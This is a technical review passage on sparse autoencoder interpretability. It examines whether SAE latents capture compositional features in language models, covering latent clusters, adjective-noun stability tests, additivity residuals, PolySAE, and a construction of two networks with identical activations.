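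Even an accurate readout of position might not involve separate parts, because position is a single quantity and each latent could cover a different range of it. Clarke and colleagues noted that a larger SAE might use one latent for each position, in which case the cluster "may not reflect composition in the underlying LM at all".

### Composition or ambiguity?

Latents can also fire together because a word has more than one possible meaning. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small that distinguishes three uses of "how":

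- degree, as in "how difficult this issue is"
- manner, as in "how doctors can ethically use" something
- a question about a state or event, as in "How did you guys meet?"

When the meaning of "how" is clear, mostly the latents for one use activate, but less clear cases, such as "how I train you", activate several at once. Clarke and colleagues suggested that the mixture may represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning. This is plausible because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation at "how" cannot depend on the words that follow, and a mixture might reflect several likely continuations. One test would be whether the relative strengths of the latents match the model's probabilities for those continuations, but the study did not check this.

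A cluster at layer 12 of Gemma behaves similarly. It fires on possessive apostrophes and separates named people or groups ("Fisher's exact test"), generic people ("the sellers' promise") and things ("the y-axes' ranges"). Between any two of these categories, one latent gradually weakens as the other strengthens.

The same gradual shift occurs between "some of" and "all of", so the activation pattern alone does not show whether a cluster reflects composition or ambiguity. The two active latents can be related in at least three ways:

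| Cluster | What it means when two latents fire | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | The day is Monday, and there is no leading space | Both descriptions are true |
| Amounts | The amount is between "some" and "all" | The true value lies between them |
| Uses of "how" | The word may express a degree or ask a question | Probably only one is true |

Only the weekday cluster is clearly compositional in the same sense as the red-square example. How the others are classified depends on how the researchers read the text.

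The shape of the graph might help show whether a cluster is compositional, but it is not a reliable guide. If one latent modifies several alternatives, it should be linked to each of them, while the alternatives rarely fire together. The weekday cluster has this hub-and-spoke shape. If several meanings are easy to confuse with one another, they should all be linked. However, the URL cluster has no hub and still looks compositional.

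### When no composition appears

Clarke and colleagues did not find a compositional code for number words, though such words might seem ideal for one. A cluster at layer 0 of Gemma fires on the words "two" to "ten" but not on digits. Two of its latents, 8129 and 6449, change in strength with the size of the number instead of combining parts. No other cluster in that layer separated the words more cleanly.

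The cluster also leaves out "one". To find out why, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect number words from "one" to "ten". Several of the cluster's latents were among the ten most similar to the probe's direction. But latent 9869, which responds most strongly to "one", was more similar to the probe than the latents in the cluster and rarely fired with them. The clustering method had therefore worked as intended, since it groups latents that co-occur. They suspected that absorption kept these related latents from firing together. The month cluster in GPT-2 has a similar gap because the SAE's latent for May is not linked to any other latent.

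### What changes in wider dictionaries

Clarke and colleagues compared how often each pair of latents fired together with the rate expected if they were independent, which is the product of their individual rates. Many pairs fired together less often than expected, and some more often. In wider SAEs, high rates of firing together were less common, and the clusters of latents that fired together were smaller. The share of latents in clusters also fell with width before levelling off.

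Part of this is unavoidable, because the average pair must fire together less often in a wider dictionary. The number of active latents per token levelled off at about 30 in GPT-2, while the number of possible pairs grew roughly with the square of the dictionary's size. Comparing how often each pair fires together with its expected rate corrects for this. The cluster sizes are still hard to compare, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each SAE, always allowing up to 200 latents in the largest cluster. That limit is 26% of a dictionary with 768 latents but 0.4% of one with 49,152. A fixed cut-off would make the comparison easier.

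The trend is still what one would expect if clusters came from a shortage of latents. Clarke and colleagues suggested that a small SAE might have to learn "red" and "circle", while a larger one could have enough latents to learn "red circle". The earlier example with ten colours and ten shapes worked the same way.

Widening the SAE might affect ambiguous clusters differently. A wider SAE could give more meanings their own latents, and several of these would still have to fire when the text was unclear, so the clusters might grow. Or it could learn a separate latent for each ambiguous mixture, but then it would no longer show how likely each meaning was. Clarke and colleagues raised both possibilities but did not measure the trend separately for compositional and ambiguous clusters. Doing so would help test whether the two types have different causes.

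### The model's structure or a coarse dictionary?

A shortage of latents probably explains the weekday cluster. The GPT-2 SAEs read the activation at the start of each layer. At layer 0, that activation is just a vector for the token plus a vector for its position. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, about twice as many as the SAE has latents, so the SAE can't give every token its own latent. Using eight latents for the fourteen forms of the weekdays saves six latents compared with using one for each form.

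However, the hub can help reconstruct all seven days only if removing the space changes each day's vector in a similar way. The coarse dictionary may explain why the SAE used parts, but not why these parts fit. The cluster is therefore reasonable evidence of compositional structure in GPT-2's token vectors. It is much weaker evidence about the model's computation, because no layer has processed these vectors yet and the study did not check whether later layers use the missing-space direction.

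The evidence for the cluster of amounts is less stable. The standard SAE at layer 12 has an average L0 of about 80. Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in an SAE of the same width with an L0 of 22, but its categories were much more distinct, which suggested less composition. The model and layer were the same, so the degree of composition depends at least partly on a setting of the SAE. They also found a similar cluster at layer 18, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of one dictionary. But the SAEs at the two layers came from the same collection and could share the same bias.

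The cleaner categories may not be the correct ones. In a toy experiment, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared SAEs with different L0s on data in which 11 correlated features were active on average. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed correlated features, and every latent was affected. With an L0 of 18, it also mixed features, but many latents were still correct. Nobody knows the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma, so the cleaner categories at an L0 of 22 could come from merging features, and the mixtures at 80 could come from allowing too many active latents.

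It is also not known how common these cases are. Clarke and colleagues looked through PCA plots by hand, concentrating in Gemma on clusters of five to seven latents, and described their search as non-exhaustive. They found Gemma's clusters generally less interpretable than GPT-2's. The most active latents on a cluster's tokens were also often outside the cluster, so the plots may have left out much of what the SAE represented on those tokens.

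Most importantly, the study reports no intervention on either model. A simple test for the cluster of amounts would be to strengthen the "all of" latent on a text containing "some of" and see whether the model continues as if the text had said "most of". If it did, this would show that later layers respond to the mixture as the researchers interpret it.

### Later work on latents that fire together

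Later studies have made it easier to find groups without searching by hand. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores pairs of latents by how much knowing whether one fired helps predict whether the other did. It keeps the top 1% of pairs, divides the resulting graph into communities, and discards any with fewer than four latents, which left 814 clusters. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) links latents by how often one fires when another does. Unlike Jaccard similarity, this measure depends on the order of the pair, so it can show which latent is more general. For example, "animal" always fires when "dog" does, but "dog" fires only a fifth of the time that "animal" does.

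These methods automate the grouping, but someone still has to work out why the latents in a group fire together. Bhalla and colleagues point out that co-activation can mean that two latents represent parts of the same structure or just that two concepts often appear in the same text. The statistical model that they used to group latents, which is based on the Ising model from physics, partly addresses this. It sets $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and fits

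$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

The $h_i$ terms account for how often each latent fires, and $c_{ij}$ is the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$.

For example, suppose a latent for cooking is active on 10% of tokens. Two other latents each fire on half of those tokens, independently, and never fire elsewhere. They occur together on 2.5% of all tokens, ten times the chance rate, and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. But given that the cooking latent is active, knowing whether one of the two fires doesn't help predict whether the other does, so the direct link between them is zero. Applying this model to the 2024 clusters would show which links remain after accounting for the hubs and for other latents in the SAE. It still would not distinguish composition from ambiguity, since both can produce direct links.

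*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) added the interventions that the earlier study lacked, but on a different kind of group. The researchers ran prompts about countries, translations and verbs through Gemma 2 2B and kept the five strongest latents on each token at every layer. They linked latents in neighbouring layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt, and removed latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining connected groups included some for particular countries and others for relations such as "capital city".

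Switching off the group for China and strengthening the group for Nigeria made the model answer a question about China's capital with "Abuja". Also replacing the group for "capital city" with the group for "language" produced "English". Across the questions about countries, changing both the country and the relation worked 90% of the time. Using only the most influential latent for each country and relation lowered the success rate to 75%.

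Deng and colleagues concluded that the model spreads concepts across groups of latents. But their groups span many layers, and a model often carries the same information from one layer to the next. A group for China could therefore contain nearly the same feature several times. Changing that feature at many layers might work better than changing it at one, even if each latent represented China by itself. The 75% result suggests that single latents often represent a usable part, which supports the weak reading of the January comment more than the strong one.

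The success rate for changing both parts was much lower for verbs, at 19%. Deng and colleagues also chose the groups for each concept by hand, using different rules for different tasks, though they think an algorithm could replace this step.

Other researchers have tested sets of latents within a single layer. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures how removing different subsets of latents changes the model's behaviour. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) examine whether the latents for "shovel" stay active when the text says "yellow shovel".

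## Do the latents combine predictably?

If a model builds "yellow shovel" from reusable parts, and an SAE has found those parts, then the latents for "shovel" should work the same way with or without "yellow". Researchers have tested this by adding a word to the text and checking whether the already active latents stay active. They have also kept the text fixed, removed different sets of latents from the activation, and checked whether their effects on the model's output add up.

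The coloured shapes show that a dictionary can fail the first test and pass the second. In the factored code, red alone activates the "red" latent, square alone activates the "square" latent, and a red square activates both. In the composed code, red alone is the activation $(1,0)$, which turns on "red square" and "red circle" with a strength of 0.71 each. Square alone turns on "red square" and "blue square". But a red square turns on only "red square", not "red circle" or "blue square", so the composed code fails the first test. If later layers just take a weighted sum of the activation, though, both codes pass the second test perfectly, because both decoders add directions.

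### Adding an adjective to a noun

Bolik and colleagues first tested whether latents combine predictably in a toy model, where each activation was a sum of known, nearly orthogonal feature directions. Each feature was present in 20% of inputs, independently of the others. They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, then compared the latents active for two features together with the combined set of latents active for each feature alone. In a 50-dimensional space, most overlap scores were between 0.8 and 1. In a 1,000-dimensional space with up to 5,000 features, only the wide SAEs passed this test, including some with fewer latents than features.

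Wider SAEs didn't always score better. When the feature directions came from a real SAE for Gemma 3 270M, SAEs with about 200 latents scored worst, and some narrower ones scored well. Bolik and colleagues caution that a very narrow SAE may pass only because many inputs activate the same few coarse latents. Still, the toy results show that a wide enough SAE can pass when activations are sums of independent features.

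The language-model test used 200 nouns, each with up to five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. Bolik and colleagues put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on the noun's own tokens. They calculated the share of the bare noun's latents that were no longer active after the adjectives were added. They tested five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

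Adding adjectives typically turned off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. The share rose with the number of adjectives and was usually higher in deeper layers, where a single adjective turned off about half. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and each later one turned off fewer of the latents still active before it.

TopK SAEs can't pass this test because they fix the number of active latents for each token. If 32 latents are active on "shovel" and adding "yellow" activates eight new ones, eight of the old ones have to switch off, a loss of 25%. The GPT-2 SAEs were TopK SAEs, so their losses are weak evidence about GPT-2. But Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in SAEs that don't fix the number of active latents.

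### Why latents fall silent

Some of the lost latents may be switching off correctly. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes right after "a", but in "This is a yellow shovel" it comes after an adjective, so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off. This would also help explain why the first adjective matters most. Bolik and colleagues make the related suggestion that the model may treat a described noun differently from a bare one. Comparing "yellow shovel" with "red shovel" would keep the grammar fixed and show how much of the loss remains.

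The count also treats all losses alike. In Gemma 3 270M, Bolik and colleagues took the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer and looked at their values before the encoder selects the active latents. On the noun, about 80% of these values were near zero, and few were strongly negative. This suggests that the latent's direction had faded from the activation, rather than that something was pushing against it. However, "near zero" included everything up to the SAE's activation threshold, so a latent that slipped from just above the threshold to just below it counted as lost. In Mistral, by contrast, almost all of the corresponding latents had strongly negative values.

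Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's SAE to earlier layers to find out whether the lost information had been present there. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. They take this as a sign that the model still uses many of these latents. They may be right, but activity in an earlier layer doesn't show that later layers depend on it, and an SAE may be less reliable on layers it wasn't trained on.

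Absorption could also stop some of the noun's latents from firing. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs were trained with a Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption, yet they still lost latents in much the same way as the other SAEs. This comparison is imperfect because the other SAEs were trained on other models. Another reason for doubt is that few SAEs are likely to have a latent specific enough to absorb "shovel" in a phrase with five adjectives.

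Interference could also explain the lost latents, because adding new latent directions can lower the measured strength of an old one. Bolik and colleagues simulated this by adding random mixtures of latent directions to the noun's activation, with each mixture scaled to the activation's length. In some Gemma layers, mixtures with only positive amounts silenced about as many latents as real adjectives did. But this happened mainly in early and middle layers, while the losses from real adjectives grew with depth, so interference is probably only part of the explanation.

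The changes don't seem to be random noise either. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the surroundings or wording of 1,000 prompts without changing the request, for example by adding irrelevant context, wrapping the request in a different format, or changing the punctuation. They looked for latents that changed a lot and usually in the same direction, then checked them on new variants. Across 27 SAEs for eight models, these latents moved in the expected direction 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for latents picked at random from those that had changed most.

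In all 27 SAEs, new contexts and formats caused larger recurring changes than small edits did. So a noun's latents might change partly because the surrounding text changed, even if its meaning did not.

Unstable latents matter for detectors built on an SAE. Mei and Ma trained simple classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts from the latents in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Unstable latents contributed an average of 0.240 to changes in the classifiers' scores in Gemma and 0.370 in Llama, compared with 0.022 in both models for other latents with similar weights. The researchers added these classifiers themselves, so the results don't show that the language models' own later layers respond to the same changes.

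### Measuring whether effects add up

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala tested how latents affect the model's output. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and gave each a 50% chance of having its contribution removed. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They then ran the rest of the model and measured one behaviour, such as how strongly it preferred the correct verb form to the wrong one.

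They repeated this for 384 subsets per prompt. They fitted a model to 256 of the subsets, giving each latent a fixed effect and adding up the effects of the latents that remain. They used the other 128 subsets to estimate the additivity residual, which is the share of the variation in behaviour that this sum doesn't explain. A residual of 0.05 means that individual effects explain 95% of the variation.

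With two latents there are only four subsets. Write $g_0$ for the behaviour with neither latent, $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the behaviour with one of them, and $g_{12}$ for the behaviour with both. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't predict:

$$I=g_{12}-g_1-g_2+g_0 .$$

The best additive fit misses each of the four values by $I/4$, so its mean squared error is $I^2/16$. Dividing by the variance $V$ of the four values gives the residual:

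$$\text{residual}=\frac{I^2}{16\,V}.$$

The table below works this out for five cases.

| Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In the second row, the joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects, but the residual is only 0.05. In the third row, neither latent has an effect without the other, yet an additive model still explains two thirds of the variation. The residual for that row would fall to about 0.017 if there were 14 more latents, each with an independent effect of 1. A low residual therefore means that additive predictions are accurate overall, but a few pairs could still interact strongly.

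### Comparing latents with rotated directions

Even a low residual might say little about the SAE. If later layers respond almost linearly to changes of this size, then any way of dividing up the activation will give nearly additive effects. To control for this, Ma, Mei and Sala mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors that cover the same subspace and have the same total. With three contributions $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, one such rotation gives

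$$\tfrac13(2c_1+2c_2-c_3),\qquad \tfrac13(-c_1+2c_2+2c_3),\qquad \tfrac13(2c_1-c_2+2c_3).$$

These still add up to $c_1+c_2+c_3$. If the low residuals came only from the subspace and the later layers, removing the rotated vectors should give equally low residuals.

The researchers compared the SAE's latents with the rotated vectors in 18 settings, covering six behaviours in each of three models. Each cell in the table gives the median residual for the latents, followed by the median for the rotated vectors.

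| Behaviour | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
| Identifying an indirect object | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
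| Comparing numbers | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

The latents had a lower residual than the typical rotation in all 18 settings. One of the largest gaps was for subject–verb agreement in Mistral, where the residual was 0.0218 for the latents and 0.1196 for the rotation. Two settings were close to ties. The latents beat the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts for comparing numbers in Mistral and 66% for indirect objects in Gemma, compared with at least 87% in each of the other 16 settings.

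This is good evidence that the latents are better units than arbitrary mixtures of them. Removing random subsets changes the activation by the same average squared amount in both cases, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. But removing a rotated vector can strengthen some contributions. Removing the first vector above, for example, leaves $c_3$ at four thirds of its original strength. Removing latents never does this directly, so part of the gap may come from the rotated removals pushing the model into less familiar states.

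Residuals were lower in late layers than in early ones in eight of nine comparisons, and the rotated vectors showed the same decline in eight of nine. Ma, Mei and Sala therefore attribute part of the decline to the shorter computation remaining after a late layer, rather than to the SAE.

### Steering with several latents at once

Adding a term for each pair of latents raised rank fidelity in all 18 settings. Rank fidelity is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the held-out subsets, and its average rose from 0.9782 to 0.9959. Individual effects had already ranked the subsets almost perfectly, so the pair terms could improve the rankings only slightly.

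Pairs mattered much more for steering, which means adding latent directions to change what the model does. Ma, Mei and Sala took 16 latents that earlier work had selected to improve Llama 3.1 8B's answers. They tried 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Adding pair terms to the individual effects lowered the residual from 0.6424 to 0.3891 and raised the rank fidelity from 0.5874 to 0.7790. In four of the subjects, however, the pair terms made the ranking slightly worse.

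Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found that the effects of steering were almost perfectly additive in a simpler setting. They generated sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, steered with two latents at once, and measured the change in a concept's log-odds with a probe on the final layer. This change was close to the sum of the changes from steering with each latent separately, with an $R^2$ between the predicted and actual changes of 0.93 to 1.00.

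The results may differ because Mueller and colleagues steered with two latents at the same layer, while the 16 latents in Llama were each at a different layer, so an early change could alter how the model responded to a later one. The studies also measured different outcomes. Log-odds change smoothly, but accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most likely, so two small changes might each leave the answer the same but together flip it.

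Additive effects can also be hard to control. In the same experiments, steering with the best latent for one concept usually changed others too. Mueller and colleagues scored selectivity by dividing the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on all the unrelated ones. The average score was between 0.25 and 0.33 for 11 of the 12 SAEs. A score of 0.3 means the side effects total more than three times the intended effect, although each may be small.

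Suppose one latent raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, while another raises sentiment by 0.5 and past tense by 2. Using both raises sentiment by 2.5 and past tense by 3. The combined effect is exactly predictable, even though each latent changes both concepts.

Looking at when the latents fired would not have revealed this problem. Most latents tracked no more than one concept, though each concept was spread over many latents. Probes for a concept kept improving as latents were added, up to at least ten. This could be another reason to study groups of latents, although, as with absorption, each group represents one property rather than a combination. The sentences were also much simpler than ordinary text.

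### Unstable sets with additive effects

The two kinds of result are compatible because the experiments vary different things. Adding an adjective changes the activation, so the encoder produces a new set of active latents. In the removal experiments, the prompt stays the same and the researchers choose which of its active latents to keep. They also fit the 16 effects separately for each prompt, so a low residual doesn't mean that a latent for "shovel" has the same effect in "yellow shovel", or even that it is active there.

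The absorbed "animal" and "dog" latents are a simple example. Suppose the "animal" direction has an effect of 2 on a later layer, the "dog" direction has an effect of 1, and the two effects add. On a prompt about a cat, the "animal" latent is active and has an effect of 2. On a prompt about a dog, only the "dog" latent is active, and its effect is 3 because it includes both directions. The effects add exactly on both prompts, even though the active latent is different.

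Nonlinear layers can give a similar result if the changes are small enough, because a smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance. Consistent with this, when Ma, Mei and Sala removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine settings.

Neither test shows whether the model has factored or composed features. A model with stable features for "yellow" and "shovel" could still fail the adjective test if the SAE had merged or absorbed them. It could also fail because the model itself represents a yellow shovel differently from a shovel.

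The additivity residual can also miss features that the SAE has wrongly merged, and it can be higher when the SAE has correctly separated them. Suppose later layers respond to "red" and "square" separately, but the SAE has merged them into one latent. That latent can only be present or removed, so there is no interaction to measure. If later layers instead respond only when both parts are present, a "red square" latent still has no interaction, but separate latents for "red" and "square" would have a residual of 0.33.

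### Decoders with interaction terms

All the SAEs discussed so far rebuild an activation by adding directions. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can't capture some combinations. Its example is "Starbucks", which it treats as a combination of "star" and "coffee" that means more than the two words occurring together. A standard SAE would have to represent "Starbucks" with either a separate latent or the same two latents it would use for any text about stars and coffee.

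PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of latent strengths to the decoder:

$$\hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i d_i+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}f_if_j\,p_{ij}+\lambda_3\sum_{i,j,k}f_if_jf_k\,q_{ijk}.$$

The direction $p_{ij}$ contributes only when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $q_{ijk}$ contributes only when latents $i$, $j$ and $k$ are all active. The weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned, and setting them to zero gives a standard SAE.

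With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE instead gives each latent a list of numbers (64 for GPT-2 Small). For each pair of latents, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and uses the products as weights to combine 64 shared directions. This adds only about 3% to the parameter count.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with standard SAEs on four models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity. On average, the best single latent for a classification task had an F1 about 8 percentage points higher with PolySAE. The gain was largest on GPT-2 Small, where F1 rose from 67.1% to 77.9% with TopK, and much smaller on Gemma 2 2B, where F1 rose from 67.7% to 68.4%.

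However, PolySAE did not improve reconstruction overall. Its error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, the same in two and lower in three. If these activations contained much structure that sums of directions miss and products capture, the extra terms should have reduced the error. The better classification suggests that PolySAE learned different latents, which may well be useful, but isn't direct evidence that the model combines features by multiplying them.

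The evidence on the interaction terms is mixed. Their strengths had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents fired together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of a standard SAE's latents. So the terms don't just reflect co-occurrence, but arbitrary terms would also have a correlation near zero. A language model rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs by how well the interaction matched the combined meaning of its two latents, and 12% scored above 0.9.

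Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts. For instance, when they added the directions for "Canada" and "oil" on a prompt about a controversial pipeline, the model named Keystone XL. PolySAE's directions worked better than a standard SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But the researchers added only the two ordinary directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, not the interaction direction $p_{ij}$. The experiment shows that PolySAE's individual latents can be combined for steering by addition, but it doesn't test the effect of the product terms.

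A smaller study also found that products added little. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an SAE on a 3-billion-parameter model, then used the SAE's latents to predict the part of each activation it had failed to reconstruct. This reduced the error by 23%, with 95.5% of the correction coming from linear terms and 4.5% from products. In a version that trained everything together, linear terms alone reduced one measure of the damage to the model's predictions by 50.9%, and adding products increased the reduction to 51.9%.

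A sum of directions therefore seems to describe most of a layer's activation well, though some of those directions may represent whole combinations of features, as a "Starbucks" latent would.

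## Can activations alone reveal which encoding the model uses?

A dictionary can describe a layer's activations accurately and still misdescribe the model. In their January 2025 post, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued that any method is likely to have this problem if it decomposes one layer's activations without accounting for how the model uses them.

### Two kinds of feature

Chughtai and Bushnaq suggested a rough criterion for each kind of feature. Features of the activations describe a layer's activations in the fewest bits. Features of the model make the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible. Each node in this graph is a feature, and an edge means that one feature helps to compute another. The two criteria can select different features because only the second depends on what later layers do.

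In their compositional example, the red square, an SAE with four latents learns one latent per object even if later layers read colour and shape independently. They doubted that changing the sparsity penalty would help, and the arithmetic supports this, because this composed code has the lower loss at any L1 penalty weak enough to leave some latents active.

Someone could design a method biased towards products such as colour times shape. Chughtai and Bushnaq called this "cheating", because the designer would need to know in advance that the model uses the product. In a real layer, colour and shape would also share the activation space with an unknown number of other features, so the designer wouldn't know where to look for a two-by-two pattern.

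The post gives three other ways in which the two kinds of feature can come apart:

- **Unused structure in the data.** Suppose a model receives two numbers and treats them as unrelated, but in the data they always lie on a complicated curve. The curve is present in the activations, so an SAE can learn it even though the model never uses it.
- **Mismatched dictionaries.** An SAE might cover a curve with 500 latents while the model uses 100 directions, which are coarser along most of the curve but finer in a few stretches that matter for its task. Nothing in the activations marks those stretches as important.
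- **By-products of a computation.** Suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. An SAE may spend latents on the other nine. In a larger example from the post, a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 functions with ten neurons each, so the average neuron contributes to 20 functions.

There is evidence for the first of these in real models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models encode linguistic properties their training task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a property matters for behaviour. The third is more contested. One commenter replied that the extra latents would at least fire on inputs where the model needs $x^2$, and tentatively doubted that they were common enough to swamp an SAE. Neither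 side had measured this.

Methods that use only activations could also miss features the model uses. Another commenter reported that features that are easy to compute can dominate activations, at the expense of harder, nonlinear ones. *Representation biases* (2025) examines whether the features researchers identify are skewed towards those that serve certain kinds of computation.

### Two networks with identical activations

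Chughtai and Bushnaq argued informally, but we can use the coloured shapes to prove their compositional case. This construction is not from their post. The four objects keep their earlier positions, from $(1,1)$ for the red square to $(-1,-1)$ for the blue circle. Suppose two networks, A and B, have the same first layer and so compute the same activation $(h_1,h_2)$ for each object. Both must output 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones.

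Network A reads each coordinate separately. It has a colour unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1)$, and a shape unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)$, and it outputs the value of the colour unit. Network B has four units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_{rs}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1), & u_{rc}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2-1),\\
u_{bs}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1+h_2-1), & u_{bc}&=\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1-h_2-1).
\end{aligned}$$

For a red square, the four values before the ReLU are 1, −1, −1 and −3, so only $u_{rs}$ fires. By symmetry, each of the other units also fires for exactly one object. Network B outputs $u_{rs}+u_{rc}$.

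| Object | Activation | A: colour unit, shape unit | B: active unit | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | $u_{rs}$ | 1 |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | 1, 0 | $u_{rc}$ | 1 |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | 0, 1 | $u_{bs}$ | 0 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | 0, 0 | $u_{bc}$ | 0 |

Network A has factored features and network B has composed ones, but an SAE trained on $(h_1,h_2)$ receives the same four points from either network. With the same random seed and data order, training produces the same dictionary. That dictionary can't be correct for both networks, because a "red" latent would be correct only for A and a "red square" latent only for B. Principal components, clustering and any other method that uses only these activations have the same limitation. Knowing the outputs wouldn't help either, because both networks give the same output for each of the four objects.

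Chughtai and Bushnaq made this point in reply to the comment about groups of latents. Even where the factored code is sparser, as they took it to be in their nine-by-nine example, the model might use composed features because those are more convenient for later layers. L0 measures how compactly a code describes the activations, but the model need not compute with the most compact code. Network B's units would be convenient, for instance, if a later unit had to fire only for red squares and blue circles. That unit could add $u_{rs}$ and $u_{bc}$, whereas no weights on separate colour and shape units would make it fire for only those two combinations.

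The construction proves that no activation-only method can be right about every network. It doesn't establish how often such methods are wrong. If almost all trained models resembled network A, a method that always preferred parts would almost always succeed. One commenter described a range of views. At one end, reasonable assumptions such as sparsity recover most of the model's features, with some exceptions that only later layers can resolve. At the other, any decomposition that ignores later layers is actively misleading. The commenter saw no conclusive argument for the second view, and the person who replied agreed, pointing out that the post's title is hedged with "may be doomed".

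An SAE can also learn a different dictionary even if the network doesn't change. Another post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, proposes that a model's true features should be a property of its weights and that researchers should be able to recognise them without the full dataset. SAEs don't meet this standard. In the toy model with two sets of two features, whether an L1 penalty favours combinations or parts depends on how often a feature appears alone, so two samples of data could yield different dictionaries for the same network. Chughtai and Bushnaq note that in practice an SAE's latents depend heavily on its training data.

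### Does training leave a trace?

Networks A and B share a first layer by design. In real networks, all the layers are trained together, so the later layers' computations could shape the activations and leave evidence of how the model uses them.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this question in two-layer linear networks, where the hidden activation is $h=W_1x$ and the output is $W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

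$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1,$$

so the hidden activations can change drastically while the outputs stay the same. In one of their examples, the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant although the network solves an unrelated classification task. The reverse also holds, since changing $W_2$ changes the function but leaves the hidden activations alone.

Some conditions remove most of this freedom. Among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the training data determine how similar any two hidden activations are, leaving only rotations and reflections undetermined. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights must also have activations that reflect the task. A network can tolerate noise in its inputs or generalise well without such activations. Since common training methods penalise large weights, real activations may well carry some information about the task.

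Braun and colleagues found similar patterns in simulations of nonlinear networks. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies the nonlinear case directly and concludes that the arrangement of activations supports inferences about the computation under some conditions but is ambiguous under others.

But none of this would distinguish network A from network B, because they perform the same task with the same activations. A researcher who correctly inferred the task would still not know which units carried it out. The theorems about linear networks don't cover this difference, because a linear network has no units that can respond to one object and ignore the other three.

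### Which interventions separate the two networks?

Changing a feature and observing the output should expose structure that doesn't affect the output, such as the unused curve. Some commenters thought researchers could use this method to determine which encoding the model uses. For composed features, however, the most obvious interventions don't reveal the encoding. The table shows what each intervention does to the two networks, starting from a red square.

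| Intervention | New activation | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the "red square" latent | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the colour with a blue object's | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the shape with a circle's | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the shape | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
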